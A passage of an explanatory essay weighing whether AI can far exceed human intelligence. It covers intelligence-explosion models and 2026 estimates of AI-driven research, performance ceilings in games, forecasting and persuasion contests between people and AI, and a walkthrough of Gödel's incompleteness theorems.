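| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 times as much | twice as much | 1.41 times the old |
| 1 | 1 | twice as much | twice as much | the same |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times as much | twice as much | half the old |

In the first row, growth accelerates even though ideas get harder to find, because the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty. Diminishing returns to research therefore rule out an intelligence explosion only if they are strong enough to bring r down to 1 or below. By the same reasoning, the proportionality thesis is stronger than the argument requires, at least when having more machines helps as well as having better ones.

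*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects that this is a model of a labour explosion, since the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. The essay therefore treats the model as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which compares progress in various fields with the research effort behind it. Thorstad relies on their result for computer chips. Chip capacity kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but keeping that pace took about eighteen times as much research effort at the end of the period as at the start. His other examples include drug development, where American regulators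 approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

The chip figures, however, imply a value of r that favours an explosion. Forty-three years at one doubling every two years make about 21 doublings of capacity, while an eighteen-fold rise in research effort is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of capacity, which puts r near 5. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, in proportion to their capacity, progress on them would have sped up enormously. They could not, and the figure should not be applied to AI software, but it shows that a field's research productivity can clearly decline while its r is still well above 1.

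Direct estimates for AI software are lower. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that efficiency triples every year. They estimate that research effort also grows about threefold a year, because staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the number of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Both growth rates are then ln 3, so r = 1, the value at which growth neither accelerates nor slows. According to Cunningham and colleagues, earlier studies from Epoch AI (2024) and the research organisation Forethought (2025) found that software progress would slow if only past ideas fed back into it. That makes β positive, but it doesn't show whether r exceeds 1.

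An estimate this close to the threshold is not much help, and its inputs are rough. A more recent estimate cited in the same paper has efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would put r at about 2.1 if effort grows threefold. The threefold estimate covers only the initial training stage. For that stage, Gundlach and colleagues' *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025) puts yearly efficiency growth at 1.5-fold in small models and 2.5-fold in the largest, which would give r values of about 0.4 and 0.8.

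Some algorithms may improve capability only when a company also trains larger models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula: capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. If this formula held, a million brilliant AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress. Alternatively, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building them, and would find other methods if the supply of chips stopped growing.

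Researchers also disagree about how much progress is limited by the need for chips to run experiments. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for the final training runs of its products, and most of the rest for experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, so that neither is much use without more of the other, extra AI researchers will have to wait for chips and r will fall well below the figures above. If better researchers can replace experiments, by choosing more informative ones or learning more from each, the shortage matters less. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle the question by studying how companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams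 randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, until they exceed humans by several orders of magnitude. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have offered very little.

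He is especially convincing about Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calculates an AI's rate of improvement by dividing the effort applied to improving it by the difficulty of improving it. He assumes that effort is proportional to the AI's intelligence and difficulty is inversely proportional to it. This gives p = 2 in the growth equation, and the AI in his model becomes infinitely intelligent in 18 months. Bostrom justified the falling difficulty by supposing that AI capacity had doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with improvements in chips and software, while effort stayed about the same, but the chip industry's effort had risen eighteen-fold.

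Thorstad's general argument from the difficulty of finding ideas is weaker. He says that even a slow fall in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the supply of AI research also compounds, and if r stays above 1, its growth outweighs the fall in productivity in every round. He acknowledges that many defenders of the hypothesis already build declining productivity into their models. His argument needs evidence that r is below 1 or soon will be, and he does not provide it.

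Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is stronger. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit and the remaining tenth not at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. A single component that can't be sped up is enough to limit the whole process, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that every component can be, especially when some involve mines, power stations and factories. Yudkowsky's answer to this kind of objection is that a pile of uranium will not push out the rod that slows its reaction, but an intelligent system looks for a way around whatever is slowing it down. How often it will find one is an empirical question. Even a tenfold speed-up, though far short of what Thorstad is arguing against, would allow ten years of research to be done in one.

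Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. In 2022 he challenged his opponents to name a plausible metric that shows exponential gains, and METR's time horizon now looks like one. It roughly tripled every year from 2019 to 2025, while the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year. The time horizon therefore grew more slowly than computing power, and the gap is wider if better algorithms are counted too. Thorstad was right that returns diminish, but they were much higher than the logarithmic returns he described. The time horizon is only one of several scales, and he could fairly ask why it should count as intelligence.

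His remaining reason is that growth runs into physical limits, such as the energy that chips use and the size of atoms. Nobody seriously disputes that, but it leaves open how far away the limits are. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows how an explosion could begin and then end. He defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like k for neutrons. It is the gain in research productivity that an improvement produces through the development process, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds, and when it is below 1, the effects fade.

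In Burtsev's example of a research approach with a finite amount left to discover, difficulty rises without bound as the discoveries run out. If the gain stays constant and the reproduction number starts at 2, then with his standard settings the number falls to 1 halfway to the approach's limit, which ends the self-amplifying phase. A new approach could start another such phase. Thorstad's arguments count against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but they do not rule out a burst like this, which might be enough to take AI well past human ability.

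### How strong is the loop in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether AI research has reached the threshold. They multiply r by two other numbers: how much research effort rises, in percent, when AI capability rises by 1%, and how much capability rises, in percent, when software efficiency rises by 1%. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their measure of capability comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points on this index, and they assume that doubling software efficiency adds the same.

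With r at 1, reaching the threshold requires each doubling of efficiency to double research effort, so each point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. One point is the gap between two successive models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

To see whether it does, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies had not then established that AI made engineers any faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. Quadrupling over 16 points works out at 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even the upper figure would mean only about 4% a point.

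The conclusion is still fragile. The next table recalculates the threshold for other estimates of how fast software efficiency grows, assuming that research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. The 9% is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight, productivity would have risen by about 19% per point over that stretch, which is above the standard threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been increasing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

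The available measures of AI-driven research are all indirect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes the change from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues cite two figures from it. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in April 2026 the model Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic's models of 2025. However, more code does not necessarily mean more progress, and better decisions do little to speed up research if experiments have to wait for chips.

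OpenAI reports that the share of its research computing power used to run its own agents for internal coding grew a hundredfold over the six months to July 2026. A company chart that the programmer Willison (2026) discusses on his blog shows the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that a steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. These figures show that OpenAI considers the agents worth paying for, but they don't measure research output.

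A test by METR measures output more directly. It uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. People need about 16 hours of work for each further 1% improvement, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, and most of that time goes on ideas that fail. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. AI agents' contributions have so far been small. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots in an orchard that take only the low-hanging apples. A new model may quickly find all the improvements it can and then stall until a more capable one replaces it, so a burst of automated discoveries won't necessarily lead to steady progress.

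Evidence about the overall pace is mixed too. METR credited most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the use of AI in research, while Naam found much slower progress on OpenAI's real research tasks than in the headline trends. Even an undisputed speed-up would not show whether the reproduction number is above the threshold, because in Burtsev's basic model more money, chips or staff make progress faster without changing that number. Conversely, a loop that has just crossed the threshold looks at first like ordinary progress. Its speed also depends on how long each round takes. With a reproduction number of 2 and six months between an improvement and its return in a better system, the effect can at most double every six months, however much research goes on in between.

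Measuring one company at a time may also miss the threshold. Suppose that an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further improvement 0.7 times as large through that laboratory's own research and 0.4 times as large through the other's, which benefits through publications, shared software or staff who change jobs. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1, but together they reach 1.1. Burtsev concludes that an industry can become self-amplifying even when none of its companies is.

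*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that the boost might also be confined to a narrow range of abilities. AI research agents need to be good at tasks with quick, checkable results, such as making code run faster. They could get better at these, and so accelerate their own improvement, without getting much better at work where success is slow or hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. However, a narrow system might also discover a method that makes learning more efficient everywhere. If AI earns more money as it improves, companies can also buy more chips and data, and this second feedback loop, which the 15% threshold leaves out, could speed up improvement further.

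In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with those in the study, because an AI could build its successor unaided even if each successor were harder to build than the last.

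## Limits set by the task

Even if AI can speed up its own development, extra intelligence only helps with tasks that leave room for improvement. Most children learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and even the most intelligent machine could only draw with them. Some researchers think people are already close to the limit in more important tasks, including forecasting and persuasion. Recent contests between people and AI are a partial test of that idea.

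### Why a task may leave little room

Computers can play some games perfectly. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their program cannot lose, and no future program will do better against a faultless opponent. A cleverer program could still win more often against weaker players by steering them into positions where they tend to make mistakes.

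Other tasks need a minimum amount of work. Suppose someone has to put ten weights in order, using only a balance that shows which of two is heavier. The weights could be in any of 10! = 3,628,800 orders. Each weighing has two possible results, so 21 weighings can distinguish at most 2^21 = 2,097,152 orders. No intelligence can therefore guarantee to finish in 21 weighings, though a known method never needs more than 22. But the proof covers only comparisons between pairs, and with a kitchen scale that displays grams, ten readings are enough.

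Chance sets a different kind of limit. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and nothing reveals in advance how a particular toss will go, the best strategy is to say "heads" every time, which is right 60% of the time in the long run. Saying "heads" on a random 60% of tosses would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and the Brier score is a common way to grade them. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone who says 50% before every toss of this coin scores 0.25. Someone who knows the bias and says 60% averages 0.24, the lowest average possible without more information. That 0.24 is the irreducible error for a forecaster who knows only the bias. Someone who filmed the coin as it left the thumb and calculated its flight might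 be right far more than 60% of the time, and so have a lower error.

Forecasts can also fail without any randomness, because small errors in measuring the present grow. If the error doubles every two days, measurements ten times as accurate delay the failure by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about 6.6 days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate delay it by only about 20 days. If the doubling time stays constant, the delay grows logarithmically with accuracy, without limit. Better measurements help less in the atmosphere, where errors in small features such as single clouds grow faster than errors in large weather systems. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead.

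However, a limit on prediction does not always limit control. Nobody can forecast the outdoor temperature a month from now, but a thermostat will keep a house at 20 degrees by correcting each error as it appears.

Some problems have a perfect answer that takes too long to find, such as the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns to the start. With the best known method that works in every case, each extra city roughly doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more cities. But nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, and the worst case may be rare. In 2006 researchers found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points in a chip-design problem, and programs routinely find routes that are only a percent or two too long. Such problems can be solved given enough time, unlike those that no algorithm can solve.

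The laws of physics limit computation, but the limit is far above the level of the brain. Rolf Landauer of IBM showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough for roughly 7 × 10^21 erasures a second at that minimum. Nobody knows how much computing the brain does, but a common middle estimate is 10^15 operations a second. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the limit allows about 7,000 times as many operations for the same energy. Even if the brain does a hundred times more computing than the middle estimate, the limit is about 70 times higher than what the brain does.

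Machines can also use far more power than a brain. A one-gigawatt data centre uses 50 million times as much. Computers that avoid erasing information could, in principle, use less energy per operation than Landauer's minimum. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 simple operations a second, some 10^35 times the middle estimate for the brain, although no known technology could come anywhere near that. The physical limits that Thorstad cites therefore leave room for enormous growth.

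### How close are people to the ceiling?

Perfect play exists in both chess and checkers, but the best humans came much closer to it in checkers. Marion Tinsley, probably the strongest checkers player ever, lost fewer than ten serious games in about 45 years. In chess, a computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a one-pawn handicap was then enough to put humans back in front, but the handicap now needed is about 2.4 pawns. Top human players were therefore at least that far from perfect play, and engines may still be improving.

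Go players had centuries of theory when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best, by four games to one in 2016. The next year its successor AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to nil. So even when a task has a ceiling on performance, people may be far below it. But a big enough head start, such as a handicap in Go, can cancel out an advantage in intelligence.

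Natural selection could have stopped increasing human intelligence well before people neared the ceiling, because bigger brains also have drawbacks. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a bigger head makes birth more dangerous. If a mutation made people better thinkers and so raised their number of surviving children by 1%, but the need for extra food and the riskier births lowered it by 2%, selection would remove it, however much it improved thinking. This undermines the argument that, because humans dominate other animals mainly through intelligence, selection should have increased it until people were near the ceiling.

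The size of the birth canal doesn't limit machines, and their owners can buy more electricity. Selection also favours individuals rather than groups. A person who invents a better trap bears the whole burden of the brain that invented it, while the neighbours copy the trap without that burden. Selection may also have had too little time. If intelligence became much more valuable with language, and language is around 100,000 years old, there have been only about 4,000 generations since. The evolutionary argument is therefore some evidence that a better brain was hard for our ancestors to grow, but very little evidence that a better mind is impossible.

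Chollet makes a more direct argument. He conjectures that efficiency at turning experience into skill has an optimum. In March 2026 posts that Noahpinion quotes, he likened increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. A nearly round ball can't get much rounder. He granted that clever individuals are not quite at the optimum and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thought people could mostly get these too by using tools.

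The first part of the conjecture is plausible, since any learner needs some minimum of evidence, but that doesn't show how near people are to the minimum. If a person learns a skill from 12 examples and the best possible learner needs 10, a machine can save at most a sixth of the examples. If the best possible learner needs only one, a machine could learn from a twelfth as many examples as the person. Nobody has worked out the minimum for realistic tasks, so Chollet's picture of human intelligence as an almost round ball is a guess.

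The blogger Alex Towell accepts that humans are close to the optimum in learning from few examples, but he objects to the part about tools. He argues in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can still think about only a handful at once and so can't see patterns that involve all 500. His example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on interactions among very many of its parts, and biologists with supercomputers had struggled with the problem for decades.

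AlphaFold is a good example of a system with an ability that people lack, but Chollet could reply that people built it and use it as a tool. If every AI system counts as a human tool, his claim becomes true almost by definition and is little help in predicting what AI will be able to do.

Noah Smith is more sympathetic to Chollet. He suggests that people may already be about as good as anyone could be at things like choosing where to have lunch, which would explain why chatbots have improved so much more at mathematics than at casual conversation. He still expects large gains from AI, because more copies, speed and memory would be useful even if the quality of reasoning levels off. One of his examples is rare earth refining, which depends on many small tricks spread among the staff, some of which they could not put into words. If workers wore cameras and the plant were full of sensors, AI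 could combine the records and quickly suggest one small experiment after another. It could do this without being cleverer than the workers, because it could handle far more data.

Smith also suspects that nature contains regularities too complicated for people to state but simple enough for AI to exploit. Language may be an example, since linguists never managed to write down rules that produced fluent text, while language models produce it easily. If science is full of such patterns, a group of people could not match AI by cooperating, because each of them would have to simplify what they knew to tell the others. But language is weak support for this, because people could already speak without knowing the rules. A better example would be a pattern that AI can use and no human ever has.

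### Forecasting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity, in an essay introduced by the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Normal Technology* (2025). They think few real tasks resemble chess, where human weaknesses let AI far outperform people. They argue that in many other tasks the irreducible error is high and people are already close to it.

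On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

For their argument to hold, the irreducible error must be high and people must be close to it, but nobody can observe that error directly. The figures in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggest that professional forecasters have a Brier score of about 0.12 on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. If the irreducible error on those questions is 0.11, forecasters can barely improve, but if it is 0.03, three-quarters of their error is avoidable. The best score so far gives only an upper limit on the irreducible error.

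Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, discusses Daniel Reeves's case for a low ceiling on forecasting. In 2010 Reeves and his colleagues found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, had errors only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports and 6% smaller for film revenues. This may be because almost everything the models missed was unpredictable. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep games uncertain, for example by capping what teams can spend on players. Compared with always guessing 50%, the markets in that study did better by 0.04 on the Brier score and Metaculus's professionals do better by 0.13, so he concludes that world events must be easier to predict than games. Reeves and his colleagues had considered the objection about evenly matched teams and found that the markets' advantage stayed small even when a strong team met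 a weak one. This supports their result about sport but doesn't show that politics is equally unpredictable.

Alexander then makes three guesses at how good a forecaster could possibly be, one of which is based on the gap between human and computer chess. He estimates that if a market gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen, the best possible forecaster would, on average, give it between 54% and 62%. He warns that the calculation is rough and that he filled in parts of it with the help of AI. If he is right, the possible improvement looks small as a change in probability, but a bank or a government might pay a lot for it.

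Accuracy can also be measured by how far ahead a forecaster can predict, and on that scale people differ widely. In a 2015 study, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that at 300 days ahead, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Most people are therefore well short of the limit, though the best forecasters may or may not be near it.

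The evidence about teams favours people, but it is old. Metaculus compared a team of its top human forecasters with a team of the best AI systems each quarter from Q3 2024 to Q2 2025. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that the humans won each time, by between 8.9 and 20 points on the platform's scale, although the smallest lead could have been due to chance. In May 2026 the top humans were still ahead of every individual AI system on Metaculus's continuous ranking.

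A few months later, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, in which hundreds of entrants forecast such things as the price of oil and whether an American state would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system with less than 150 hours of work and a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, as Hindustan Times points out, and the questions covered only four months.

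The Cup also gave the most points to those who stayed closest to the truth for longest, which should favour a machine that can keep checking the news. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, attributes AI's advantage mainly to speed and capacity rather than judgment. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's electoral board. The forecaster writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. This supports Smith's view that AI can get ahead by doing more work rather than by reasoning better.

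ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several systems from superforecasters in overall accuracy. The best of them, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that a forecaster exactly as good as the superforecasters would fall at least as far behind them as this system did 41% of the time by luck. For the next systems the figure was about 15%, which is weaker support for parity. These results don't prove that there is no difference, and the institute says they fit parity better than superiority.

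The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison with newer systems relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. It adds that many of the questions concern subjects such as sport and temperature records rather than new political situations. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that almost exactly matched the market prices it was shown (a correlation of 0.994), so a high score may partly reflect copying.

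These results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, because the Cup and ForecastBench both mix geopolitics with other subjects, and neither tests AI against a team of trained people with tools. *AI is not normal technology* nevertheless counts the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as false or soon to be. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gave a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans on geopolitical questions by the end of November 2026. But Khoja would count a win over superforecasters working without AI, which is easier than beating a team with tools.

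It is harder to say whether the human level is close to the limit. If it is, AI's scores should soon level off slightly above it. The 527 forecasters on ForecastBench were shown market prices, and Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that none had beaten those prices by more than luck could explain. The superforecasters' median forecast was one of the two that came close. Perhaps market prices reflect nearly everything anyone can know, or perhaps there are too few questions to reveal a small advantage. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on American interest-rate decisions, which would mean that market prices are not at the limit there.

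Predictions about AI give another reason to doubt that forecasters have reached the limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A repeated error in the same direction looks avoidable, although some experts think it may be a single miss that affected many related questions. Forecasts over decades and forecasts of a policy's effects remain largely untested, and the gap between current skill and the limit could be quite different for them.

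### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

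| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it. The debaters' own improvement of 1.0 point could have been due to chance.

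The AI normally answered almost at once with about 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made it write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it lost its lead and tied with the coached ones (95% interval for the difference: −1.7 to 1.6 points). Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, those who made more claims persuaded more, and the total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones.

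The AI's advantage in these conversations therefore seems to have come from how much it could write rather than from better arguments. This fits Chollet's distinction between intelligence and a machine's other advantages, and it is a clear example of speed helping, as Smith expects. It is evidence against Chollet's idea that people can mostly get the same advantages from tools, since practicing with the AI was not enough for the debaters to match it. But the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters could not use prepared text, which a real campaign could do.

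In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Changing people's opinions about a policy does not test that. Persuading them to give away part of a £1 bonus is at most a weak test, because although giving costs them money, they may be glad to help a children's charity. The results therefore do not refute the prediction, but they are strong evidence against the broader idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, because AI changed opinions roughly 1.5 times as much as elite debaters did.

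The lasting effect was much smaller. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. One conversation with a stranger may never change most people's minds for long, however persuasive the stranger is. Nobody has tested whether the effects would add up over many conversations.

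## What Gödel's incompleteness theorems prove

The limits set by tasks, such as a perfect game of checkers, apply to both people and machines. Gödel's theorems are about formal systems, and they limit machines only because a formal system is equivalent to a machine that lists statements.

### Formal systems and machines

A formal system has a precisely defined language, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A mechanical procedure must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The last statement in a proof is a theorem.

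Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and logical words such as "not" and "for every". Some of its axioms are simple rules of calculation. The others are cases of induction: if 0 has a property, and the number after x has it whenever x does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many of these induction axioms, one for each property the language can express, but a computer can easily check whether a given statement is one of them. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is far stronger, and with the axiom of choice added, it is enough for ordinary mathematics.

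A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove false statements. A system is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. Anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, which makes it complete but useless.

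A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares and a finite number of states. At each step it reads the symbol in one square. The symbol and the current state determine what the machine writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next (Aaronson, 2020, *The Busy Beaver Frontier*). The machine either halts or runs forever.

For every formal system, some Turing machine lists exactly its theorems. The machine goes through all strings of symbols, shortest first, checks whether each is a proof, and prints the last line of each proof it finds. Every theorem has a finite proof, so the machine eventually prints every theorem.

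Conversely, if a machine prints every logical consequence of its own output, some formal system proves exactly the statements the machine prints. Each printed statement gives the system one axiom, which repeats the statement once for every step the machine had run. If the machine prints A at step 5, for example, the axiom is "A and A and A and A and A". Anyone can check a proposed axiom by counting the copies and running the machine for that many steps. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, calls the match between formal systems and Turing machines a basic theorem of the theory of computation.

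Listing theorems is easier than deciding whether a given statement A is a theorem, because a machine that has listed theorems for a year without printing A may still print it tomorrow.

### Building the Gödel sentence

The first incompleteness theorem, in its modern form, states that every consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic is incomplete. Even Robinson arithmetic, which has only seven axioms and no induction, is enough.

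Gödel's proof begins by coding statements as numbers. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2. The statement "0 = 0" then has the symbol codes 1, 2, 1, and using these as powers of the first three primes gives

2^1 × 3^2 × 5^1 = 90

Splitting 90 into its prime factors recovers the statement. A proof is a list of statements, so it can have a code number too.

Claims about proofs now become claims about numbers. Checking whether x is the code of a proof in F of the statement with code y is a mechanical task, and the language of arithmetic can express every such task. For any particular x and y, F can prove the correct answer. "The statement with code y is provable in F" then means that some number x passes this check. This formula is written Prov(y).

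The last ingredient is a statement that refers to its own code. Take any formula with one blank, such as "x is even", and let n be its code. Filling the blank with the number n gives a complete statement, whose code we can call d(n). Calculating d(n) is also mechanical, so F can express it. Now take the formula

not Prov(d(x))

This formula has a code as well, say b. Filling its blank with b gives the Gödel sentence:

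G(F) = not Prov(d(b))

By definition, d(b) is the code of the statement obtained by putting b into formula number b. That statement is G(F). F can prove that this calculation is correct, so F proves that G(F) is true if and only if G(F) is not provable in F.

People often paraphrase G(F) as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns that this is misleading, because F proves only that G(F) and the statement that G(F) is not provable in F have the same truth value, not the same meaning. G(F) is an enormously long statement of arithmetic to the effect that no number passes a certain mechanical check.

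### Why F cannot settle it

Suppose that F proves G(F).

1. Some number is the code of that proof. F can check this, so F proves that G(F) is provable.
2. F also proves that G(F) is true only if it is not provable. Having proved G(F), F therefore proves that G(F) is not provable.
3. F has now proved a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

A consistent F therefore cannot prove G(F). This makes G(F) true, because G(F) is true exactly when F cannot prove it.

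Showing that F cannot refute G(F) takes an assumption beyond consistency. If F proves "not G(F)", it proves that some number is the code of a proof of G(F). If F is consistent, no such number exists, and F also proves for each number 0, 1, 2, and so on that it is not the code of such a proof. This doesn't make F inconsistent, because a proof is finite and so cannot combine these infinitely many results into a proof that no number is the code of a proof of G(F).

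Gödel ruled out this situation by assuming that F is ω-consistent (omega-consistent), meaning that F never proves that some number has a property while also proving for each individual number that it lacks the property. A weaker assumption, 1-consistency, is enough. It means that if F proves that some number passes a mechanical check, then some number does.

Some consistent systems do not meet this condition. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove G(PA), so adding "not G(PA)" as an axiom produces another consistent system. That system is not sound, because the new axiom is false.

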